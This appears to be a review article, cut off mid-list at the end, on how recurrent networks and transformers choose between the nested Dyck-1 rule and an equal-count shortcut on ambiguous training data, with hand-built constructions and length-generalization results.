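# Selecting between a generalizing algorithm and a shortcut when both fit the training data: evidence from Dyck and counter languages

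## What does it mean for two algorithms to fit the same training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples. Even a perfect match doesn't determine which procedure the network carries out, because two procedures can agree on every training example and disagree on other inputs. Strings of brackets are a small, exact example of this, since each competing procedure can be written in one line of algebra and a short program can find the strings on which they differ.

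### Two rules for brackets

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. Dyck-1 is the set of correctly nested strings of one bracket type, such as `(()())`. Dyck-k has k bracket types, and each closing bracket must match the type of the bracket it closes, which rules out `([)]`.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for labelling bracket strings. In a string of n brackets, o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols.

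- Equal-count rule: accept if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested rule: accept if o(n) = c(n) and, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The difference o(j) − c(j) is the depth at position j. Both rules require the depth to end at zero. The nested rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero, so it accepts exactly the strings in Dyck-1. Four strings of length four illustrate both rules.

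| String | Opens | Closes | Depth after each symbol | Equal-count rule | Nested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()()` | 2 | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `((()` | 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | reject | reject |
| `()))` | 1 | 3 | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject |
| `))((` | 2 | 2 | −1, −2, −1, 0 | accept | reject |

The string `))((` is a separating example, an input on which the competing rules give different answers. The sixteen possible strings of length four include three more: `)()(`, `)(()` and `())(`. Since every nested string has equal counts, the equal-count rule accepts every separating example and the nested rule rejects it.

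The two rules disagree on equal-count strings that are not nested, and these are common. Of the equal-count strings of length 2m, only one in m + 1 is nested, so at length 20 the rules disagree on ten out of every eleven. Even among all random strings of length 20, they disagree on about one in six. An ordinary random sample would therefore soon include such strings, and an experimenter who wants the two rules to be indistinguishable has to leave them out deliberately.

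Li and colleagues filtered their training data so that both rules label every string the same way. Half of the strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. The set contains 200,000 distinct strings of at most 40 brackets, and each network goes through it five times. Data that two or more rules label identically is called ambiguous data.

More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Suppose f and g are two rules, and S is the set of strings that the sampling procedure can produce. If f(x) = g(x) for every x in S, then f and g have the same loss on any sample from S, however large, so the labels give no reason to prefer either one. Which rule the network learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of the network and its training procedure to favour one generalization over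 another.

To find out which rule a network has learned, Li and colleagues test it on 1,000 separating examples. Their score, OOD accuracy, is the share of these strings that the network rejects. It is 0% for a network that follows the equal-count rule and 100% for one that follows the nested rule. Some trained transformers score near 0% and others near 100%. Like Li and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) use this task in *Patterning* because both rules reach perfect training accuracy on it.

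The designer chose to score the nested rule, Dyck-1, as correct, and an equal-count network is mistaken only relative to that choice. If `(` is a deposit of one coin and `)` is a withdrawal of one coin, the nested rule describes an account that is never overdrawn and ends the day at zero. The equal-count rule also requires the account to end at zero but allows overdrafts during the day. Either rule is sensible to check, and the filtered training set fits both equally well.

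### Counter languages

Both rules are programs for a simple kind of computer called a counter machine. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, defines it as a device with a finite number of internal states and a finite number of integer counters. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and at each symbol it can change its state and add a fixed amount to a counter, subtract one, or reset the counter to zero. It can test whether a counter is zero but cannot otherwise read its value. A counter language is one that such a machine can recognise.

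The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the language of n a's followed by n b's. The machine adds one for each a and subtracts one for each b. On `aabb` the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts. On `aaba` the last a comes after a b, so the machine enters a state from which it can only reject.

Both bracket algorithms need only one counter, which goes up by one for each `(` and down by one for each `)`. The equal-count machine accepts a string if the counter ends at zero. The nested machine, which implements the intended algorithm, does the same but has an extra rejecting state, which it enters permanently if a `)` arrives while the counter is at zero. This check is the only difference between the two machines, and a network that has learned to count brackets perfectly may still lack it.

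### Networks, objectives and tests

Experiments on these languages use recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version, a squashing function keeps each of these numbers between −1 and 1. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell without that limit, along with gates that control what the cell keeps, drops or adds at each step. A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a stack of layers, with no running state. Within a layer, each attention head computes, for every position, a weighted average of information from the positions available to it, and the weights show where the head "attends".

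Every training run also depends on a seed, the number that determines the random initial weights or the order of the data. Two runs with the same architecture, strings and settings can reach different solutions because their seeds differ.

The output a network must produce matters as much as how the network is built. A classifier reads the whole string and accepts or rejects it. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that formal language theory is about this task, although many experiments have used substitutes. One substitute is language modelling, in which the network assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Another is next-symbol prediction, in which the network states, after each prefix, which symbols could come next in a valid string.

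Whether a dataset is ambiguous can depend on its labels as well as its strings. After the prefix `()`, the nested rule forbids a closing bracket, while the equal-count rule permits one because a later `(` could restore the balance. Accept-or-reject labels on `()()` therefore fit both rules, but next-symbol labels on the same string fit only one. Butoi and colleagues note that next-symbol labels can carry information about strings that are not in the training set. Li and colleagues train their networks as classifiers, so their labels do not distinguish the two rules at all.

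An in-distribution test uses new strings from the same sampling procedure as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses strings that the training procedure excluded, such as longer strings or separating examples.

### Three ways to fit the data without the intended algorithm

Suppose the designer wants the nested rule and the network has a perfect training score. The network may still have learned a wrong rule, such as equal-count. Equal-count is an exact rule for a different language, and it gives a definite answer for every string of every length.

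A network may also have learned a rule that only approximates the intended algorithm. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) illustrates this with a memory cell that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After n of each, the cell stands at 0.01n instead of zero. At n = 10 the residue is 0.1, which a threshold at the output can absorb. At n = 100 it is 1, and the string that brings the cell closest to zero has an extra b. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on aⁿbⁿ failed in this way. It was trained on values of n up to 100 and was correct up to n = 256, but beyond that it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one extra b.

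A network can also fit the training data by memorising it, without learning any rule for the language. In the classic demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard networks easily fitted images whose true labels had been replaced with random ones, though their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels still differ substantially from each other on unseen inputs, so memorising a training set determines very little about how a network will treat new cases. People can memorise too. To guard against this, *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, an experiment on human learners of a counting language, tests them on sentences one level deeper than those they practised on.

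Different tests catch these solutions, and no single test catches them all.

| What the network has learned | New strings, in-distribution | Much longer strings, filtered in the same way | Short separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested rule | correct | correct | correct |
| Wrong rule (equal-count) | correct | correct | wrong |
| Inexact rule (nested, with a drifting counter) | correct | fails | correct |
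| Memorisation | close to guessing | close to guessing | close to guessing |

The equal-count row is the easiest to overlook. If an experimenter tests on strings ten times as long as the training strings but still filters out separating examples, an equal-count network makes no errors. Testing only on short separating examples can miss a different problem, because a network whose counter drifts can still score perfectly on them.

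Memorisation is the easiest to rule out. Li and colleagues removed duplicate strings before splitting their data, so every string in the in-distribution test was new to the networks. All their transformers scored at least 99% on that test, which a lookup table could not do.

### Where the problem comes from

Linguists were the first to base an argument on data that fit more than one rule. English speakers turn "the walrus can giggle" into a question by moving "can" to the front. Two rules fit this example: move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for sentences such as "the walrus that will eat can giggle", where the first auxiliary is "will" but the correct one to move is "can". In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Noam Chomsky held that children hardly ever hear such questions yet all learn the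 main-clause rule, so they must have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, turned the argument into an experiment on recurrent networks. They trained the networks without any of the questions that separate the two rules, then tested them on questions of that type. Later work has kept this design. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, describe it as a common recipe, with a training set consistent with both rules, one test set that is ambiguous in the same way, and another on which only the structural rule gives correct answers. Li and colleagues applied the idea to brackets. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) state the principle behind all of these experiments: "Any finite training set is consistent with multiple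 generalizations."

Machine-learning researchers came to the same problem through failures in applied systems. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many of these in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, including a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. They sort decision rules into nested sets: those that solve the training data, the fewer that also solve an in-distribution test, and the fewer still that also solve OOD tests. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails outside it. By this definition, equal-count and the drifting counter are both shortcuts, while memorisation is overfitting. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution is the intended one lies "in the eye of the beholder". When an AI system learns a goal and acts on it, the corresponding failure is called goal misgeneralization.

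In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat underspecification as a property of the training pipeline rather than of the solution it returns. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases in which the shortcut improves accuracy on that distribution. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the diagnosis, so the classifier that scored best in training had to use them, and every well-trained copy would be expected to have the same flaw. Under underspecification, the better solution is just as accurate on the held-out data, and copies that differ only in their random seed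 behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

The bracket task is underspecified by design, because the nested rule fits the training data as well as the shortcut does. Researchers can therefore use it to find out what leads a network to learn one of two equally accurate solutions. It has little bearing on failures like the ink marks, where the shortcut fits the training data better than the intended rule.

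### What "reliably" means

A training set-up reliably selects the intended algorithm if nearly every seed produces the intended rule and that rule holds far outside the training range.

Seeds matter because models that differ only in their random seed can fit the same data and still generalize very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found a similar spread on grammar tasks among models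 trained with 50 different seeds, all of which had perfect in-distribution accuracy.

A single successful run therefore proves only that success is possible. Butoi and colleagues report the best run and the average separately. On parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s, their best LSTM run was perfect on strings of up to 500 symbols. When they used no strings longer than the training strings to guide the runs, ten LSTMs averaged 90%. Averages can also hide differences between networks. A mean OOD accuracy of 60% in the bracket task could mean that each network rejects 60% of the separating examples, or that six networks in ten have learned the nested rule and the rest have learned the equal-count rule.

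The number of seeds limits how strong a claim can be. If five runs out of five succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper bound drops to about 6% with 50 successes out of 50, and to 3% with 100 out of 100. Ahuja and colleagues' main comparison used five seeds per condition, and Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, so even if every run in either study succeeded, training could still fail fairly often on other seeds.

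A network can fail on separating examples or on longer strings, so the requirement about range has two parts. Butoi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500, which is a hard test for a counter that drifts. Li and colleagues' separating examples are no longer than their training strings, so an OOD accuracy of 100% on them is good evidence that a network applies the nested rule up to 40 brackets, but doesn't show whether it would still do so at 400.

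## Which algorithms can recurrent networks and transformers run on these languages?

A network can learn to apply the nested rule to 400 brackets only if some setting of its weights makes it do so. Researchers can show that such a setting exists by building a working network with hand-chosen weights, though training may still not find those weights. A proof that no such setting exists means that no amount of training can produce the algorithm.

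### The LSTM counter

At each step t, an LSTM updates each entry of its memory cell by the formula

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t).

Here c is the stored value, not the number of closing brackets. The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate value g lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its previous hidden state. Weiss and colleagues gave a recipe for turning this update into a counter. Push both gates to their upper limit of 1, which saturates them, and make g equal to +1 for a symbol that should raise the count and −1 for a symbol that should lower it. The update then becomes

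c(t) = c(t−1) + g(t).

On `aaabbb` it runs as follows.

| Symbol | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(t) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| c(t) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The rest of the network reads the cell through the squashing function tanh, which maps 0 to 0, 1 to 0.76, and every larger count to a value between 0.96 and 1. A threshold at 0.5 therefore separates zero from any positive count. A counter machine only tests whether a count is zero, so it doesn't matter that 8 and 9 are nearly impossible to tell apart after tanh.

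Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, followed this recipe to build a complete language model for aⁿbⁿ. Two of its three cell entries hold the constant 1, and the third holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. Once the b's begin, the network predicts another b until the counter reaches zero, and then predicts the end of the string. It made no errors for n from 1 to 1,500, while the best network of the same size that they trained failed at n = 73.

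If the forget gate f is slightly below 1, the counter loses part of its count at each step. An input of about 7 to the gate gives f = 0.999. If f stays at that value and the rest of the update is exact, then after n a's and n b's the cell holds −(1 − fⁿ)²/(1 − f) instead of zero. For small n this is close to −n²(1 − f), so the error is about 0.1 at n = 10 and almost 0.9 at n = 30. Lan and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the relevant weights by 127. A gate with an input of 127 falls short of 1 by about 10⁻⁵⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away.

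For the nested rule, the LSTM also needs a permanent record of any violation, which a second memory entry can hold. This entry starts at zero, and its forget gate stays at 1. Its input gate opens when a `)` arrives while the counter is at zero. This happens if the gate's input is L · (s − 0.5 − tanh c(t−1)), where L is a large number and s is 1 for `)` and 0 for `(`. On `())(`, the counter runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The second entry rises to 1 at the third symbol and never falls. The network accepts a string only if both entries end at zero. One recurrent layer is enough because the network processes every prefix in turn and can check each one.

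Even this solution cannot count past 2²⁴ (16,777,216), a depth no bracket experiment comes near. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number exactly only up to that value, so adding 1 to it no longer changes the stored number.

### Recurrent networks that run out of room

The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state by h(t) = tanh(Wx(t) + Uh(t−1) + b), where x(t) encodes the current symbol and W, U and b are weights. Because tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, all the possible counts have to fit in that interval. Weiss and colleagues point out that such a network can count in steps small enough to fit the counts in its training data. On longer strings, the hidden value moves into the flat part of the tanh curve, where neighbouring counts become indistinguishable.

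The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular relative of the LSTM, has the same problem for a different reason. Its update is

h(t) = z(t) · h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) · h̃(t),

where the proposal h̃ lies between −1 and 1. A single gate z decides both how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. Keeping all of the old value means adding nothing. The result is always a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it can never leave that range. The LSTM has separate gates for the two jobs and can set both to 1. If a designer ties them together, so that i = 1 − f, the LSTM loses its ability to count without limit in a single entry. In Weiss and colleagues' experiment, a GRU trained on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 100 was already accepting strings with one b too many at n = 39.

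Replacing tanh with ReLU(x) = max(0, x) removes the upper limit on the values in the hidden state. A recurrent network with ReLU can count the a's in one entry and the b's in another, and a small network at the output compares the two counts. These networks are hard to train because their gradients tend to grow too large.

*A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) classifies the architectures by the languages they can recognise at finite precision. GRUs and simple squashing networks can recognise exactly the regular languages, which are those a machine with a fixed number of states and no counter can recognise. LSTMs can recognise every language that a simplified counter machine can, but none outside the counter languages. Neither aⁿbⁿ nor Dyck-1 is regular, because each requires distinguishing an unlimited number of counts.

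Taken literally, though, finite precision rules out unlimited counting in every network. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, observe that m hidden numbers of k bits each can take only 2ᵐᵏ combinations of values, so a recurrent network with such a state is a finite-state machine. They prove that this holds even with ReLU. The same argument applies to the LSTM. The contrast that Weiss and colleagues draw is therefore best read as a difference in how high and how reliably the networks can count. A saturated LSTM counter makes no error until it reaches the largest whole number it can store exactly, while a squashed counter becomes unreliable at the modest counts that experiments test.

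### Depth divided by position

A transformer has no running state to add to, so it must get the depth another way. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, showed how to do this with attention. Their construction represents `(` by +1 and `)` by −1, and uses an attention head that weights every position in the prefix equally. At position i, the head outputs the average of these values so far, which is the depth divided by i.

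This ratio is enough for both bracket rules because dividing by a positive number leaves the sign unchanged and keeps zero at zero. Recovering the count itself would take a much larger network. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analyse a counting mechanism that has to undo the division attention performs. They prove that the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every position separately, then needs a width that grows in proportion to input length.

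Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformers, set out a complete nested check in two layers:

1. The first layer's attention computes depth divided by position at every position.
2. The first layer's feed-forward network computes an error signal, E = max(0, −depth/position). It is positive wherever the depth is below zero and zero everywhere else.
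3. The second layer's attention averages E over the whole string and stores the result at the last position.
4. The string is in Dyck-1 if this average and the final depth ratio are both zero.

Here are the steps for one nested string and one separating example.

| | `(())` | `())(` |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Depth ÷ position | 1, 1, 1/3, 0 | 1, 0, −1/3, 0 |
| Error signal E | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1/3, 0 |
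| Average of E at the last position | 0 | 1/12 |
| Final depth ratio | 0 | 0 |
| Result | accept | reject |

In *An Algebra of Transformers*, Wang, Wang and Kang (2026) later verified this construction algebraically. It leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers in use include.

The error signal from a violation shrinks as strings get longer. In a string of length n that is nested except for a final `)(`, the depth is −1 at position n − 1. The error signal there is 1/(n − 1), and averaging over the string reduces it to 1/(n(n − 1)), which is 1/1,560 at length 40 and 1/159,600 at length 400. To give a yes-or-no answer, the network needs a threshold below which it treats a number as zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* sets this threshold at 1/n², so the designer has to fix a maximum length in advance.

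If the threshold is right for 40 brackets, then at 400 brackets a lone violation near the end produces a signal about a hundred times too small to register. The network accepts the string, as a network with the equal-count rule would. A transformer can therefore run the nested algorithm correctly at its training lengths and still give equal-count answers on some much longer strings. The LSTM counter doesn't have this weakness, because the gap between a depth of zero and a depth of one is the same at any length.

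Rounding inside the attention head also limits the length of input it can handle. A head that averages over a prefix of n symbols gives each symbol a weight of 1/n. If the hardware rounds every number to a fixed precision, these weights become zero beyond some length, and the head can no longer attend to anything. The theory in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) avoids this by leaving the sums inside attention unrounded and rounding only the result. In practice the limit can be high, because Bhattamishra and colleagues calculate that with r bits of precision their construction works up to lengths exponential in r.

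### Why the nested rule takes a second layer

The equal-count rule needs only the average over the whole string, which one layer can compute. The nested rule needs a comparison at every prefix and then a summary of those comparisons. A transformer's first layer can compute the depth at every position in parallel, but a position can't use the others' results until the next layer.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* makes this exact. C-RASP is a small programming language in which a program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, compare counts, and combine the outcomes with "and", "or" and "not". Writing # for "the number of positions so far where", the two rules are:

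- Equal-count: #[`(`] = #[`)`].
- Nested: #[`(`] = #[`)`], and #[ #[`(`] < #[`)`] ] = 0.

The extra condition in the nested rule counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones and requires that count to be zero. This puts one count inside another, so the program has depth 2, while equal-count has depth 1. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove that, with their treatment of rounding and no position encodings, transformers with k layers can recognise exactly the languages that programs of depth k can define. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), which includes a C-RASP program for Dyck-1, a width of only twice the number of subformulas in the program, plus a constant, is enough.

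Depth 1 is not enough to recognize nesting, because a depth-1 program's answer can depend only on the total number of each symbol and on the last symbol. The strings `(())` and `)(()` each have two opens and two closes and end in `)`, so a depth-1 program gives both the same answer, although only the first is correctly nested. Making a one-layer transformer of this kind wider does not remove this limit.

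Experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with the theorem. None of their one-layer transformers learned the nested rule, while their two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule. The theorem does not strictly guarantee this result, because it concerns strings of every length and the experiments used strings of at most 40 brackets. Still, a one-layer network that scores 0% on separating examples probably could not represent the nested rule, so its failure is little evidence of which rule training favors. That can be tested only in networks that can run both rules.

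### Several bracket types: counters or a stack

Languages with more than one type of bracket differ in whether they restrict how the types interleave. In a shuffled Dyck language, each type has to nest correctly on its own, but the types can overlap freely. For example, Shuffle-2, the version with two types, contains `([)]`. To recognise Shuffle-2, a network runs the Dyck-1 algorithm once for each type. An LSTM keeps a separate counter and record of violations for each type, and a transformer computes a separate depth ratio.

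Dyck-2 includes `([])` but excludes `([)]`. A separate counter for each bracket type isn't enough to distinguish them, because on both strings neither counter drops below zero and both end at zero. The network has to track the order of the open brackets, which calls for a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top item, which must be of the same type.

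Adding more counters does not solve the problem. Twenty opening brackets of two types can form 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences, each of which needs a different sequence of closing brackets. Two counters that move by at most one per step can reach at most 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations of values in those 20 steps. The machine's internal states multiply that figure by a constant, and each further counter multiplies it by 41. But each additional bracket doubles the number of sequences, while the number of combinations grows only as a power of the length. Any fixed set of counters therefore has too few combinations to tell all the sequences apart once the strings are long enough.

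A recurrent network can store a stack in one number if its precision is unlimited. In Korsky and Berwick's scheme for two bracket types, `(` changes the stored number s to (s + 2)/5, and `[` changes it to (s + 4)/5. The closing brackets reverse these steps, with `)` changing s to 5s − 2 and `]` changing it to 5s − 4. On `([])`, s goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.88, 0.4 and back to 0. On `([)]`, the third symbol produces 5 × 0.88 − 2 = 2.4, which is above 1 and so reveals the mismatch. Other entries in the hidden state add up such errors, so later symbols cannot cancel them.

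Storing the stack this way requires high precision. Each bracket takes up additional digits, so the maximum depth grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a similar older scheme, which divides by four, can hold roughly 15 items in 32-bit arithmetic. A counter can exceed 16 million because its range doubles with every extra bit.

Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, found a matching divide in trained networks. They trained small LSTMs to predict the permitted next symbols on strings of up to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. The networks got every prediction right on a median of 99.35% of the longer strings for Shuffle-2 and 0.2% for Dyck-2. Even on new strings of the training lengths, the Dyck-2 median was only 31%.

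Many experiments cap the nesting depth so that recognition doesn't require an unlimited stack. Dyck-k-D has k bracket types and a maximum depth of D. With two types and a depth of at most 10, there are only 2,047 possible stacks, so the language is regular and even a GRU can recognise it in principle. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a transformer construction that cancels matched pairs in D rounds. The first round marks every matched pair whose brackets are adjacent, and each later round does the same while ignoring the brackets already marked. On `([])`, the first round marks `[]` and the second marks `()`. On `([)]`, no adjacent brackets match, so none are marked and the network rejects the string.

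*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer's width must grow linearly with string length to recognise Dyck-2, even when brackets nest at most two deep. The proof depends on having two bracket types, so it does not carry over to Dyck-1.

Two-layer transformers can also handle a language with capped depth without using one round per nesting level. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types and a depth of at most 10. The learned solutions resembled an algorithm in which the first layer computes the depth at each position and the second uses it to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements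 of brackets within the depth limit but only about 75% accurate on deeper strings.

### Cheaper algorithms and where they break

Each of these languages also has algorithms that use less machinery than the intended one and agree with it on many strings.

| Cheap algorithm | Language it imitates | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if the first symbol is `(` | Dyck-1 | `((` |
| Equal-count | Dyck-1 | `)(` |
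| Equal-count, and the first symbol is `(` | Dyck-1 | `())(` |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's in any order | aⁿbⁿ | `ba` |
| Lookup by length | aⁿbⁿ | the first n above the training maximum |
| Counter with a leak | any counter language | when the accumulated error passes the output threshold |
| Depth capped at the training maximum | Dyck-1 and Dyck-k | the first deeper string |
| One counter shared by all bracket types | shuffled Dyck | `(]` |
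| A separate counter for each bracket type | Dyck-2 | `([)]` |

The first-symbol check can't fit Li and colleagues' training data by itself, because it classifies every nested string correctly but only half of the others. Yet some of their one-layer networks gave exactly the same answers as this check on separating examples while classifying ordinary test strings correctly. A network that required equal counts and an initial `(` would do both. Of all separating examples of length 20, 55% begin with `)`, so this network would reject 55% of them. An experimenter who looked only at its OOD accuracy might conclude that it had half-learned the nested rule.

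Lookup by length works for aⁿbⁿ because the language has only one string of each even length, so a hundred stored cases cover every n up to 100. It does not work for Dyck-1, which has more than six billion strings of length 40.

A capped depth is harder to notice because ordinary strings are shallow. On average, a random nested string of 40 brackets reaches a maximum depth between six and seven. A GRU that tracked depth correctly up to 15 and no further would pass almost any in-distribution test and also reject most separating examples. It could still fail on 16 opening brackets followed by 16 closing ones, a string of only 32 symbols. A test for this shortcut therefore needs deeper strings, but they don't have to be longer than the training strings.

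## Do networks that score perfectly on a counter language really count?

With the right weights, an LSTM can count exactly into the millions, but training on short strings may produce weights that count only approximately. A slightly inexact counter gives correct answers until its errors add up, so a perfect score on short strings can't rule it out. Researchers have therefore tested for length generalization, which is correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training. As they used longer strings and stricter tests, they repeatedly found that networks with perfect scores on earlier tests had learned an inexact rule.

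### Early success, and strings that are off by one

Gers and Schmidhuber, in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, reported what they believed were the first recurrent networks to learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a language that requires two counters. According to *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023), they reported in a fuller 2001 account that an LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 30 was correct up to n = 1,000, and one trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ up to n = 40 was correct up to n = 500.

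These successes depended heavily on the training method. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ only up to n = 10. With ordinary gradient descent, ten networks were correct up to n = 28 on average, and the best reached 52. When they switched to a Kalman filter, which uses information from all earlier steps to decide each weight update, the average rose to 434. At another setting, one network was correct up to n = 10,000. Both methods used the same training strings and could fit them perfectly.

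Gers and colleagues describe the trained networks as using a counter whose upward steps are slightly smaller than its downward steps. Such a counter drifts, but if the difference is small enough, a test that stops at n = 500 can't distinguish it from an exact one.

Strings with nearly equal counts can also reveal such errors. Weiss and colleagues trained their networks as classifiers, on both valid and invalid strings. For each invalid string they drew the numbers of a's and b's independently, so only about one in fifty was off by a single symbol. A network could therefore do very well on ordinary test strings without being able to tell n from n + 1. To check this, they built a test of 1,000 strings in which each count was within two of the same number n, with n up to 200. On aⁿbⁿ the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. Some of the GRU's errors were well inside its training range. For example,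 after training on aⁿbⁿcⁿ up to n = 50, it accepted a string of nine a's, ten b's and twelve c's.

The LSTM that passed this test still had a counter that drifted, and it began to fail on aⁿbⁿ above n = 256. The LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, also up to n = 50, was correct up to n = 100. Above n = 100 it also accepted strings with one extra b, and above n = 120 it rejected the correct strings. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the LSTM had learned the essence of counting but carried it out imprecisely.

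### Brackets at twice and twenty times the training length

A counter for aⁿbⁿ rises through the a's and then falls through the b's, but a counter for Dyck-1 can change direction any number of times, which Suzgun and colleagues call dynamic counting. They trained LSTMs with three hidden units on a next-symbol task, using 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 brackets. Nine of ten LSTMs made no errors on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 brackets, and the tenth got one string wrong. The median GRU got 84% of these strings right, and the median simple recurrent network got 7%. An LSTM with a single hidden unit also learned the language, and its memory cell rose at each `(` and fell at each `)`.

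Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting, but their longest test strings were only twice the training length. The task also requires less than the full nested rule, because every string in training and testing was valid. To reject an invalid string with such a network, an experimenter compares each symbol with the network's predictions and stops at the first forbidden one. The network never has to remember a violation, as a classifier must. A perfect score is therefore evidence of a good counter and a working test for zero, but it does not test that memory.

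A network can also score perfectly on an easier task without learning the language. On Dyck-2, the same kind of LSTM got a median of only 36% of its training strings right. But when Suzgun and colleagues had a four-unit LSTM predict only the last closing bracket of each Dyck-2 string, it reached 100% on both the training and test sets. Its memory cells appeared to count in a complicated way instead of maintaining a stack.

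In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) repeated the Dyck-1 experiment and added a test on 100 strings of 1,000 brackets, twenty times the training maximum. They used networks with a single recurrent unit and analysed ten of each type. They trained thirty ReLU networks and kept the best ten, because many did not learn the task at all.

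The LSTMs were again almost perfect up to 100 brackets, but none of them got any 1,000-bracket string entirely right. Their first error came at symbol 917 on average. The ReLU networks failed at symbol 872 on average, and the GRUs much earlier, at symbol 473. One ReLU network got 4% of the strings right, and every other network got none. The ReLU networks lasted longer than the GRUs even though they had done worse on strings of 52 to 100 brackets, where they averaged 74% and the GRUs 92.5%.

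To find out why the counters failed, El-Naggar and colleagues built strings that repeat a block of j opening brackets followed by j closing ones, so j is the maximum nesting depth. Every string had 2,000 brackets, and j ranged from 10 to 1,000. The LSTMs and GRUs did better when j was small, so their errors depended on depth as well as length.

With j = 500, the depth first returns to zero at symbol 1,000. Each type of network tended to fail in a different place.

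- Most LSTMs failed shortly before symbol 1,000. Their counters came down faster than they went up and reached zero too soon. A forget gate slightly below 1 would have this effect, and the researchers found few networks in which any gate had saturated.
- ReLU networks mostly failed at symbol 1,000 itself, because their counters had come down too slowly and were still above zero. Some failed earlier. A ReLU counter needs no saturated gates, only steps up and down of exactly equal size, which may explain how training occasionally found a good one.
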